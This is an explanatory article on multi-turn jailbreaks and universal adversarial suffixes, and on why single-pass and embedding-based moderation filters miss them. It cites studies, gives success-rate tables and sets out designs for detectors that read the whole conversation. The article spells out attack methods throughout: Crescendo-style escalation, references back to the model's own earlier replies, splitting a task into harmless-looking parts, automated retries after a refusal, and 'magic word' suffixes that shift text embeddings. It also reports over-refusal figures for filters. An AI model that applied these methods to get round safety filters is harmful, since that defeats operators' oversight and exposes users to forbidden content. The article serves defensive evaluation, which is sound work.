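# Multi-turn jailbreaks and universal adversarial suffixes against single-pass classifiers and embedding-based moderation

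## What moderation filters do and how the two attacks get past them

A moderation filter is a program that checks text on its way into or out of a chatbot and blocks what the chatbot's operator forbids. Developers train the large language model that writes the answers to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of making a forbidden request so that the model answers it anyway. Operators therefore add a filter as a separate check, and the model behind it is called the guarded model.

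Many filters are single-pass classifiers, which score each piece of text once and keep no memory of earlier text. This design is simple and needs little computation, but two attacks exploit it. A multi-turn jailbreak spreads a forbidden request over several messages in one conversation, so that no single message looks bad enough to block. A universal adversarial suffix is one short string that causes a model to misclassify many different texts when added to them.

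### One message through a guarded chatbot

A user's message goes first to an input filter. If it passes, the guarded model writes an answer, and an output filter checks that answer before the user sees it. A block at either point puts a stock refusal in place of the answer. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole path as

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

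where P is the prompt, meaning the text the user sends. The inner filter acts on the prompt and the outer one on the answer.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, ran 970 test prompts through such a system and recorded whether each one ended in a block at the input, a refusal by the guarded model, a block at the output, or an answer. The guarded model was a small open one with 1.5 billion parameters, and the filter was Jev, a model that returns a probability for a judgment the developer specifies. Without any filter, the guarded model answered 527 of the 720 harmful prompts (73.2%). With an input filter, it answered 17 (2.4%). The filtered system also turned away more harmless prompts. It rejected 27 of 250 from a set that tests for excessive caution (one asks how to choke an opponent in judo), compared with 3 without the filter.

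### Three kinds of filter

The smallest filters are fine-tuned classifiers. A developer further trains a compact language model on labelled examples so that it gives each text a single score. One example is Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which has 86 million parameters. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) timed it at 4 milliseconds per turn on a data-centre graphics processor. But it caught only half of the harmful prompts on a benchmark whose harmless prompts cover the same topics.

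A larger language model can instead judge the text against a description of what the operator forbids. Meta's Llama Guard is fine-tuned for this job. According to *SoK*, a survey of such filters by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), it first decides whether a text is unsafe and then assigns it to a category of harm. On the benchmark on which Prompt Guard 2 failed, Llama Guard 4 caught 86% of the harmful prompts and took 43 milliseconds per turn. A general-purpose model with suitable instructions can do the same work, but more slowly. GPT-5 Nano took 317 milliseconds, some of it network time.

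The third kind works on text embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, usually several hundred or a few thousand, so that texts of similar meaning point in similar directions. The usual measure of "similar direction" is cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of two lists by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) each have length 5, and their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/(5×5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The dot product of a and c = (4, −3) is 12 − 12 = 0, so their similarity is 0 and they are perpendicular.

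Embedding-based moderation uses these numbers in place of the text. Galinkin and Sablotny (2024), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, tested two versions. The first stores the embeddings of known jailbreaks and known harmless prompts and gives each new prompt the label of its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity. The second trains a random forest, a vote among many small decision trees, on the embeddings. On their own test data, the nearest-neighbour version missed 12.0% of jailbreaks and flagged 3.1% of harmless prompts, while their best forest missed 21.9% and flagged 0.9%. The forest's results varied widely between datasets. It missed 81% of the jailbreaks in ToxicChat but only 4.4% of those in JailbreakHub, which comes from the same group of collectors as most of the training data. ToxicChat comes from a different source.

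NVIDIA uses this design in a commercial service that classifies a single user-supplied prompt. Its model, *nemoguard-jailbreak-detect*, takes an embedding of 768 numbers and returns a yes or no with a probability. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) suggests that the classifier matters less than the embedding. The researchers first retrained the embeddings to separate harmful from harmless text. Classifying by distance to a few stored prototypes then came within 0.3 percentage points of a trained classifier's accuracy on two benchmarks, and within 1.8 points on a third. If detection depends this heavily on the embedding, an attack that displaces the embedding is likely to hurt both trained classifiers and prototype-based detectors.

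### Why the cheap filters see all the traffic

The filters and the guarded model run one after another, so their delays add up. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, give the total delay as

L = T_pf + T_llm + T_rf + 2T_net

that is, the time of the prompt filter, of the guarded model and of the response filter, plus a network delay for each filter that runs as an outside service. An output filter that waits for the finished answer also prevents the chatbot from displaying text as the model writes it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, avoided this at Anthropic with an output filter that updates its score at every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score exceeds a limit. Their input and output filters together added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model.

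According to *PGuard* (2026), running a second large model as a guard raises the total serving cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the guarded model alone, while a light add-on to the guarded model raises it by 2 to 4%. Khatri and colleagues likewise detect signs of harm in the guarded model's internal activations in under a millisecond. But an operator who uses the guarded model through another company's API usually cannot access those activations and needs an external filter.

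Attacks are rare, so ordinary users bear nearly all of this delay, as *NeuroFilter* (2026) points out for filters on AI agents. In its tests, one pair of always-on language-model filters added an average of 2.82 seconds per query. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) set a 100-millisecond limit for its production system and found that models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic could not meet it consistently. Smaller self-hosted models rejected bad requests about as well but blocked far more legitimate ones.

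Cost also limits which filter an operator can use. Xin and colleagues measured 0.028 seconds per sample for Llama Guard and 7.22 seconds for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which also cost just under one US cent per sample, or $9,600 per million. An operator can afford to run o3 on a few doubtful cases, but hardly on every message. Operators therefore usually run a cheap filter on everything, with or without a better one behind it, so most attacks meet the cheap filter first.

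### Thresholds and error rates

A filter returns a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the system blocks. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jev's scores averaged 0.98 for the bluntest harmful prompts, 0.87 for harmful prompts from a harder set, and 0.14 for the harmless ones. Raising the threshold therefore let more of the harder prompts through but barely changed the result on the blunt ones. An operator who tests only with blunt requests will underestimate how much the threshold matters.

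They also tried two thresholds. The system sent prompts scoring below 0.3 straight to the guarded model and blocked those scoring 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the guarded model answered and Jev scored the answer. Only 79 of the 970 prompts needed this second check. Refusals of harmless prompts fell from 10.8% to 4.0%, but answers to harmful ones rose from 2.4% to 5.6%. The second check was fairly crude, since 6 of the 13 answers it blocked were harmless. It scored the answer without the prompt, whereas an exchange classifier evaluates the two together.

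The false refusal rate is the share of harmless messages or conversations that a filter blocks. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal, but studies differ in what they count as success. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) counts a conversation as a success for the attacker if the user sees at least one answer that breaks the rules. Its unit is the turn, one user message together with the model's reply. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted any answer to a harmful prompt that did not look like a refusal. One of them read a random sample of 40 such answers and found that 6 were safe.

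A filter's detection rate and its false refusal rate mean little without each other. In tests by Xin and colleagues, the first version of Meta's Prompt Guard caught nearly every jailbreak at the input but also flagged every harmless comparison prompt, which makes it useless as a filter. Zhang and colleagues account for this by comparing attack success at a fixed false refusal rate of 5%. At that setting, between 31% and 48% of multi-turn attacks written by human testers succeeded against the filters they compared. Harmless prompts chosen because they sound alarming also produce many more false refusals than everyday traffic. Sharma and colleagues reported that their filters raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

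Another measure, the AUC (area under the curve), needs no threshold. It is the chance that a filter scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one. Suppose two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The filter ranks three of the four harmful-harmless pairs correctly, missing only 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the filter tends to score harmless text above harmful text.

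Results also depend on what the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access has the model's internal parameters and can calculate how each change to a text would move the score, while one with black-box access can only send text and see the output. A commercial filter that looks like a black box may still be partly open. For example, NVIDIA names the embedding model its filter uses in its documentation, and anyone can download that model under a permissive licence. An attacker could therefore study the embedding step without querying the service.

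### A forbidden topic in small steps, and a suffix that moves the score

The operator of a reading-club chatbot might forbid it to reveal the murderer in a particular detective novel. If a user asks for the murderer's name, the input filter blocks the request.

A multi-turn jailbreak spreads a forbidden request across several messages. For example, a user might ask for a list of the characters in a murder mystery, then where each of them was on the night of the murder, then for that answer as a timeline, and finally for the missing entry at eleven o'clock. The last message contains nothing forbidden because its meaning depends on the earlier turns, which a single-pass classifier does not receive. Crescendo, a well-known multi-turn jailbreak, follows this pattern by starting with innocent questions and escalating through references to the model's own replies.

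A filter can still catch a multi-turn attack if the last message or answer openly states the forbidden thing. Xin and colleagues found that only 4% of Crescendo attacks on two OpenAI models passed Llama Guard, which they attributed to the harmful end of the conversation remaining detectable. However, Albrethsen and colleagues, who work for a company with a rival filter, tested a broader mix of multi-turn attacks and found that Qwen3Guard, a judge with 8 billion parameters, caught only 36% of them, compared with 95% of single-message jailbreaks. The two test sets differ in more than the number of turns, though.

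In the suffix attack, the user again asks outright for the murderer's name but adds an irrelevant word at the end. Suppose the filter blocks any prompt with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 to a stored forbidden example at (4, 3). The plain question has the embedding (3, 4) and a similarity of 0.96, so the filter blocks it. The added word moves the embedding to (0, 5), which lowers the similarity to 15/25 = 0.6. The filter now lets the question through, though any human reader would see that it is the same question.

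In *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found real words that have this kind of effect on many texts. Some of these words push a text's embedding towards the mean direction, which all of the model's embeddings already lean towards. On one embedding model with 7 billion parameters, a single word lowered the AUC of a simple input filter from 0.86 to 0.60. The AUC of the matching output filter fell from 0.82 to 0.23, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

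### Misleading the filter and misleading the guarded model

To succeed, an attack must get a message past the input filter, make the guarded model produce the forbidden content, and get that content past the output filter if there is one. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it defeats both the guardrail and the guarded model's own safety training.

An attack's success rate against the model can differ widely from its success rate against the filter. Xin and colleagues tested two attacks on the open model Vicuna-7B, with OpenAI's moderation service as the filter. One attack, tuned to break the guarded model, got harmful output from the model without the filter 98% of the time, but the filter caught every attempt. The other, which disguises the request as a programming task, passed the filter in 81% of cases but worked on the model without the filter only 12% of the time.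 Either attack would look strong to someone who measured only its higher rate. The 81% is also not the filter's error rate, because an output filter should pass harmless answers.

The word "suffix" is used for attacks that differ in the same way. Some suffixes push the guarded model into complying but may not lower a filter's score. The words that Liang and colleagues found act on the embedding rather than pushing the guarded model to comply. To affect the output filter as well, the attacker has to get the guarded model to end its answer with the word. In trials on commercial chatbots, some of the researchers' successful attacks combined such a word with a fictional framing that had failed by itself. They reported individual cases without a success rate and could not inspect the filters involved.

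A multi-turn jailbreak can use the same messages to get past the filter and to get the guarded model to comply. Each message escalates only slightly, which keeps its score under the filter's threshold, and the model's own earlier replies make the last request look like a natural continuation.

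## Finding out what a message-by-message filter misses

A single-pass classifier can check every message of a conversation and still miss a multi-turn jailbreak. In some cases no improvement to the classifier would help, because single messages do not contain the difference between an attack and ordinary use. Let s(m) be the score that a filter gives to a message m. If attackers send only messages that ordinary users also send, and in the same proportions, then for every threshold t

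P(s(m) > t | attacker) = P(s(m) > t | ordinary user)

The filter flags both groups' messages equally often at every threshold, so its AUC is 0.5. This is true however the filter computes s, whether it is a small classifier, an embedding-based filter or a large language model that reads one message at a time.

Suppose ordinary users of the reading-club chatbot ask either who had a key to the library or who left the dinner table at eleven, then rephrase the same question. Someone who wants the murderer's name asks one of these questions and then the other. Each question makes up half of the messages in both groups, so a filter can't tell the groups apart from single messages, but it can every time by comparing each user's two messages.

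### Two harmless questions that identify the murderer

Real attackers seldom match ordinary users this closely. More often, each message is slightly suspicious and the combination is much more suspicious. Suppose there are 10,000 harmless conversations and 10 attacks. Message A, about the key, and message B, about the dinner table, each occur in 5% of the harmless conversations, and ordinary users who send A are no more likely than others to send B. All 10 attackers send both.

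A filter that flags every conversation containing either message catches all 10 attackers, but also flags 10,000 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) = 975 harmless conversations. A filter that flags only conversations containing both messages catches the same 10 attackers and flags 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 25 harmless conversations.

| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
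| Flag A or B | 10 | 975 | 1.0% |
| Flag A only | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |
| Flag A and B together | 10 | 25 | 28.6% |

A single-pass classifier that catches every attacker can do no better here than flag A alone, which produces 20 times as many false alarms as flagging the pair.

But assuming that A and B are independent makes the pair rule look better than it is. A reader who is curious about the keys is probably curious about the alibis too. If half of the harmless users who send A also send B, the pair rule produces 250 false alarms, still half as many as flagging A alone. A tester whose harmless test conversations jump between unrelated subjects would therefore overestimate how much a filter gains from reading the whole conversation.

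*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes a general version of this argument. An attacker who knows how the parts of a forbidden text fit together, or can get the model to explain it, can request the parts separately and assemble them. The paper's example is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Its individual functions can be harmless, so a filter that judges each function separately must either allow them all or refuse a good deal of ordinary programming help. If the attacker requests the parts in separate conversations, reading one whole conversation is not enough either.

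### Escalating, referring back and splitting

Multi-turn jailbreaks get their messages to look ordinary in three main ways, and a single attack may use all of them.

A message-by-message filter can miss gradual escalation, as in Crescendo, an attack that Russinovich, Salem and Eldan developed at Microsoft and described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). They tested the effect of small steps on the open model LLaMA-2 70b, with the mild goal of getting it to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word. They estimated compliance from the probability that the answer would begin with "Sure" rather than with "I", as in "I cannot". When they asked for a history of the word straight away, the estimate was 36.2%. When they first asked a harmless question about the history of English profanity, it rose to 99.99%.

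Another method is to refer back to the model's own answers. In the same experiment, the last message asked for a paragraph using a particular word but referred to that word only as "it", and the estimated compliance was 99.9%. When the researchers replaced the pronoun with the word itself, compliance fell below 1%. This is a single example on an old model, but it is awkward for anyone building a filter, because the wording that worked best on the guarded model also gave a single-pass classifier the least to go on.

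The third is to split a task into parts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a decomposition attack as a sequence of requests q₁, …, qₖ that together accomplish a harmful aim, although no single request does. The requests need not become more extreme as the conversation goes on.

Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Speak Out of Turn*, split each of 520 harmful questions into two or three milder ones on average. They put these to commercial models over successive turns and used the final turn to combine or invert the earlier answers. GPT-4, acting as judge, rated 38% to 39% of the resulting conversations with GPT-4 as harmful. When the researchers put the same sub-questions into a single message, the rate fell to 9.6%. For Gemini Pro, it fell from over 80% to 22%. Milder wording therefore explains only part of the effect, and the rest comes from spreading the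 questions over turns.

Blocking one message does not end such an attack. Russinovich and colleagues also built a program to run Crescendo automatically. When the model refuses or a content filter responds, the program deletes the last message from the conversation and tries another wording, up to ten times. If the filter has no memory, each retry has almost no downside for the attacker.

### Designing the test

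An operator can start by writing each forbidden request as one plain message, as a multi-turn conversation, and as a single message containing all the user's turns from that conversation. The plain message shows whether the filter recognises the topic at all. If the filter catches the combined message but misses the separate turns, it lacks memory of earlier turns. If it misses both, the wording hides the intent, and giving the filter the conversation history may not be enough.

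The attacks should come from both people and programs. People find approaches that nobody has automated, while programs can run thousands of attempts and adapt to each refusal. Rerunning a stored set of conversations takes less effort, but it has two weaknesses. Stored sets often contain only attacks that have already worked, and *MultiBreak* (2026), for example, keeps only message sequences verified as successful. Stored messages may also refer to answers that a different model never gives. When Russinovich and colleagues replayed successful Crescendo conversations on other models, most tasks still succeeded at least sometimes, but less often than with an attack tailored to the model. A filter that stops a stored set may therefore still fail against a live attacker.

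The tester also has to fix the attacker's budget. According to *MT-JailBench* (2026), a higher success rate may come from better prompts, a better way of deciding when to retry or change direction, or a larger search. On 50 harmful tasks, the automated version of Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of individual attempts against GPT-4, but it succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 98% of the tasks. The higher figure is closer to what a patient attacker would achieve.

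The choice of judge can matter just as much. Of the conversations with GPT-4 that Zhou and colleagues wrote manually, GPT-4 rated 39% as harmful, Llama Guard rated 8.5% as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged none. The researchers reviewed some cases by hand and agreed with GPT-4. Someone who uses one filter to decide whether attacks on another succeeded may be counting only the attacks that both would catch, so it is worth reading at least a sample of the conversations.

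Each attack also needs a label for the turn at which it becomes harmful, because a filter that reacts after the forbidden answer has reached the user is too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* uses two such labels for AI agents, which can act through software tools. The "goal onset" is the first message in which the agent commits to the harmful aim, and the "execution onset" is the tool call that carries it out. In one example, an agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It commits to mailing out the stolen data at message 67 and makes the tool call at message 68. The benchmark is also meant to credit a warning at message 25, when the agent first commits to a harmful step. For a chatbot, the matching label is the first answer that contains forbidden content. The tester should record both whether and when the filter reacted, since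 a flag on a harmless opening question may be luck.

The harmless conversations should come from real users and be about as long as the attacks. Length matters because each message gives the filter another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of ten-message conversations. The tester also needs many harmless conversations, because even if a filter flags none of 1,000, its actual false refusal rate could be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level.

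### Human attackers and paired prompts

Two datasets from 2024 supplied much of the early evidence. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced human testers to attack four models with extra safety training. Up to three testers had 30 minutes each for each of 240 harmful requests. Human reviewers and then GPT-4o checked the successes. The researchers compared the results with six automated single-turn attacks, counting a request as broken if any of the six worked.

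| Defence | Human testers, multi-turn | Any of six automated attacks, single-turn |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |

The fourth model, Cygnet, was closed. Human testers jailbroke it on 70.4% of the requests, while its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks in a different set-up.

These gaps reflect more than the extra turns. The human testers could also think, adapt and change the model's randomness setting, and Li and colleagues warn against a direct comparison. Still, 91.6% of the successful human attacks on these requests took more than one turn. A later test without human attackers also suggests that extra turns help. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against a model with circuit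 breakers, the kind of defence that RR refers to. Earlier work had found that circuit breakers cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%.

Li and colleagues published their successful attacks as Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), a set of 537 conversations with 2,912 user messages. Many later tests of filters use MHJ, and their results are affected by how the researchers made it. They ran no separate filter while collecting the attacks, so the people writing the attacks had no reason to keep their messages inconspicuous. The researchers also removed the models' answers before publication, so anyone testing a filter that reads answers must generate new ones.

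In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of turns more directly by sending the same text either as one message or split across several. Their attacks replaced the revealing words in a harmful request with innocent ones and gave the model a list for translating them back. The multi-turn version sent each list entry as a separate message. Across eight models and 382 hand-labelled cases, the single-message version succeeded 21.0% of the time and the multi-turn version 24.1%.

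The averages are close, but the prompts that succeeded often differed between formats. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only in pieces and 8.3% only as a single message. For GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single message and none only in pieces, perhaps because the model often failed to understand the divided version. The researchers ran each prompt once, so chance may account for some of these differences. Even so, an operator who tested Claude 3 Opus only with single messages would have missed a large share of the attacks that worked.

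Gibbs and colleagues also tested filters on these attacks, and the results depended heavily on the model behind the filter. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-3.5 and without access to earlier messages, missed 45.5% of the divided attacks. On GPT-4 it missed none, but it also flagged 96.1% of harmless conversations written in the same format. A judge the researchers built, also on GPT-4, missed none and flagged 2.1% of those harmless conversations, but it flagged 35.7% of harmless conversations that contained alarming words.

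Both GPT-4 filters did worse when the attack came as a single message, with NeMo Guardrails missing 51.8% and the researchers' judge 14.1%. One likely reason is that a flag on any message counted as a block, so splitting the attack gave the filter more chances to catch it. The pieces also look strange, since few people send a chatbot a list of word substitutions one entry at a time. These attacks therefore do not meet the condition that each message look ordinary.

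### Message scores against real conversations

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested the argument from single messages more directly. They used GradSafe, a detector that calculates how the guarded model's parameters would have to change to make it reply "Sure" to a prompt, and compares that change with the one for known unsafe prompts. In the simplest version, they scored each user message separately and gave the conversation the highest of those scores. The harmless comparison set was 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs.

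| Attacks | Detector | AUC on single messages |
|---|---|---|
| 537 MHJ conversations | GradSafe | 0.81 |
| 149 successful Crescendo attacks | GradSafe | 0.50 |
| 149 successful Crescendo attacks | Llama Guard 3 | 0.14 |

Single messages helped identify the human attacks. At a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless conversations, GradSafe caught 51% of the MHJ attacks. On Crescendo it did no better than guessing, although nobody had tuned the attack against it. Llama Guard 3 scored most Crescendo conversations as less suspicious than ordinary ones, and at the same 10% false refusal rate it caught none of them. Sheta and colleagues point out that Llama Guard normally judges answers as well, but here it received only the user's messages. When they read the successful attacks, they found that the questions were neutral and formal and the harmful content was in the model's answers.

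Conversation length may account for part of the Crescendo result. The researchers matched the harmless conversations in length to those in MHJ, which average more than five user messages, while the successful Crescendo attacks averaged about three. Each conversation's score was that of its highest-scoring message, so the longer harmless conversations had more chances to score high. Matching the lengths would probably raise the Crescendo figures somewhat, but it seems unlikely to raise 0.14 enough to make the detector useful.

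The contrast between MHJ and Crescendo is also hard to explain. Li and colleagues labelled each of the 537 MHJ attacks with its main tactic. Only 109 consist of turns that seem harmless in isolation, while another 146 are direct requests. GradSafe did slightly better on the harmless-looking attacks (AUC 0.80) than on the direct requests (0.76), the opposite of what one might expect. Human testers may leave traces in their wording that an automated attacker does not. Whatever the reason, a good result on MHJ does not mean that a filter will also catch Crescendo.

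The same experiments show why the harmless test conversations must be realistic. Sheta and colleagues first used 183 conversations that a language model had written about subjects such as cooking and travel. With these as the harmless examples, a version of GradSafe that scored three messages at a time reached an AUC of 0.98 on MHJ. The AUC was only 0.76 when they used real conversations from WildChat instead. The threshold that looked best on the artificial conversations flagged 8.7% of them but 90.9% of the real ones, so an operator who relied on the artificial set would have deployed a filter that blocks most harmless conversations.

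If the missing information lies in the combination of messages, a detector should be able to recover it when given the whole conversation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) offers some support for this. It looked for a direction in language models' internal activations that separates harmful from harmless conversations, and found that the separation was best with the full conversation and generally weaker with a single message. However, GradSafe did worse on MHJ when given all the user's messages at once, so adding history does not help every detector.

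### When extra turns help the defender

A longer conversation also gives the defender more evidence, and some models use it well. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) turned 466 unsafe medical questions into four-turn conversations. The first turn was the plain question, such as whether bleach is safe for cleaning a wound. In the next three, an attacker who could see the model's replies pressed for an answer, for example by claiming urgency or medical training. Another language model rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 3 or more as unsafe.

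| Guarded model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

The two models looked equally safe after one message, but under the same attacker, one then gave far more unsafe answers while the other gave almost none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly named the manipulation in 0.9% of its first answers and 38.8% of its fourth answers. When a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, wrote the attacks, the share of unsafe answers at turn 2 rose to 49.4%. The later turns of that test are not usable because the attacking model often refused to write an attack and the program sent its refusal as the user's message.

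Sheoran and Hao also tested a light input filter, GPT-4.1-mini instructed to sort each message into one of five kinds of medical risk or mark it as harmless. It also read the earlier conversation, so it was not a single-pass classifier. When it found a risk, it placed a warning before the message for the guarded model to read, rather than blocking it. Unsafe answers at turn 4 fell from 78.8% to 26.6%, even though the filter named the right kind of risk only 48.5% of the time at that turn. It still recognised some risk in all but 1% to 7% of the attack messages at each turn.

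This is good evidence that an imperfect filter can help a weak model, but it barely tests the filter against hidden intent, because the attacker asks the forbidden question openly in the first message. When the filter read only that message, it missed just 5.4% of the harmful questions. A filter that blocked instead of warning could have stopped most of these conversations before the pressure began.

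But the false alarm rate on 100 harmless prompts was 45%, or 16% when Claude Sonnet did the sorting. Those prompts come from a set that tests for excessive caution, so the rate for ordinary patients would probably be lower. Sheoran and Hao nevertheless consider 45% unacceptable for clinical use.

The widest comparison comes from Cisco, which sells AI security products. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested each of 15 commercial models with 2,006 single-turn prompts and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all 15. An attempt counted as a success if the attacker reached the goal set for it. The table shows nine of the models.

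| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

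Multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single prompts on all three Amazon models. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn success rate of all 15 models, although about a third of the single prompts worked on it. Conley and Chang do not explain why. Their results show that spreading an attack over several turns does not always make it stronger, but also that a low single-turn success rate can be misleading. Single prompts succeeded almost as rarely on GPT-5.4 as on Claude Opus 4.5, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on Claude Opus 4.5.

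Some of the differences may come from the attacks themselves. Conley and Chang compared the two kinds of attack on the same models, but unlike Gibbs and colleagues, they did not write each request in both forms. They also favoured prompts with a record of success, so the rates do not measure how often attacks succeed in everyday use. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks, so an operator needs to test the exact configuration users will have.

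Conley and Chang tested the models without any filters, so their figures show how much each model would depend on one. If the figures hold up, an operator of Nova Lite would gain most from a better filter for single messages. Gemini 3 Pro is more vulnerable to attacks spread over a conversation than to single-message attacks, and a message-by-message filter is weakest against attacks of that kind.

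## Choosing what reads the conversation, and how much of it

If an attack differs from ordinary use in how its messages combine, the obvious remedy is to let the filter read more of the conversation. When the reading-club user asks for the missing eleven o'clock entry, a filter that reads the last few messages also reads the request for a timeline. Only the full history shows that the conversation began with a list of the characters and moved step by step towards the murderer.

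The operator must also choose what reads the conversation. It could be an existing filter, a small detector trained on whole conversations, a separate language model that reasons about the user's aim, or the guarded model itself, trained to assess intent before it answers. This choice seems to matter more than how much of the conversation it reads. Some filters did worse when researchers gave them more history, and models trained on conversations did best.

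### Windows and full histories

A conversation-level detector gives one score to the whole conversation so far. The simplest way to build one is to join the messages into a single text and run an existing filter on it after every new message. In a conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each, a single-pass classifier reads 24 × 256 = 6,144 tokens. A filter that rereads the full history each time reads 256 × (1 + 2 + … + 24) = 76,800 tokens, or 12.5 times as many. Limiting the filter to the four most recent messages reduces its total to 23,040 tokens.

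A short window of recent messages saves computation, but an attacker can push an earlier request out of it with harmless exchanges. Two are enough if the window holds four messages.

A longer window may not help much by itself, though. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) tested the general-purpose model Llama 3.3 70B as a detector in two set-ups. In the first, it read the last four messages, caught 36.2% of attacks and flagged 3.4% of harmless conversations. In the second, it read the whole conversation and answered three separate questions, about the user's intent, the possible harm and known jailbreak patterns. A majority vote of the answers caught 37.0% of attacks and flagged 3.2% of harmless conversations. Flagging a conversation after any single "yes" raised these figures to 47.1%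 and 5.8%.

Both the instructions and the amount of text differed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of window length. Still, a large general-purpose model was not a good detector even with access to the full history.

### Encoding the messages, then relating them

Hu and colleagues, who work at the security company Zscaler, built a detector with two levels. One level encodes each message separately and the other looks for relations between the messages. It works as follows:

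1. The detector marks each message as the user's or the chatbot's and cuts it to at most 256 tokens.
2. A text embedding model with 278 million parameters encodes each message without reference to the others. It produces a summary vector of 768 numbers for the message and another vector for each token.
3. A smaller network takes the summary vectors, adds information about their order and speaker, and compares each one with all the others. At this step the detector can connect a question in the ninth message with one in the third.
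4. The same network also looks back at the token vectors, so that it can use a telling phrase that the summary has lost.
5. The network combines the results into one vector for the conversation, giving some messages more weight than others, and converts that vector into a probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

Encoding the messages separately saves computation because of how a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, handles text. In each layer, it compares every token with every other. If the detector joined 24 messages of 256 tokens, each layer would make

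(24 × 256)² = 6,144² = 37,748,736

comparisons. Encoding the messages one by one takes 24 × 256² = 1,572,864, which is 24 times fewer. The second level adds little. It has 25 summary vectors, one for each message and one for the whole conversation, so each of its layers makes 25² = 625 comparisons between summaries and 25 × 6,144 = 153,600 between summaries and tokens.

The total saving is smaller than these numbers suggest, because much of a transformer's other work grows in proportion to the number of tokens and stays about the same when messages are encoded separately. With separate encoding, an operator could also store the vectors of earlier messages and encode only the newest one. Hu and colleagues do not describe doing this and give no figures for delay.

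They trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks, and tested it on 14,038 others. To find out which parts mattered, they also trained versions with parts of the second level removed.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full two-level detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Compares messages, no look back at tokens | 90.8% | 5.1% |
| Looks back at tokens, no comparison of messages | 78.3% | 3.0% |
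| Averages the message vectors | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, for comparison | 78.3% | 5.8% |

Comparing the messages with one another accounts for most of the extra attacks caught. Looking back at the tokens mainly reduces false alarms, perhaps because an innocent lesson that gradually becomes more advanced progresses much like an escalating attack, and the detector needs the exact words to tell them apart. The version that only averages the messages caught almost as many attacks as Claude Opus 4.7, a far larger model, and flagged fewer harmless conversations, so training on this kind of data helped a great deal even without the second level.

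### How far to trust the 92%

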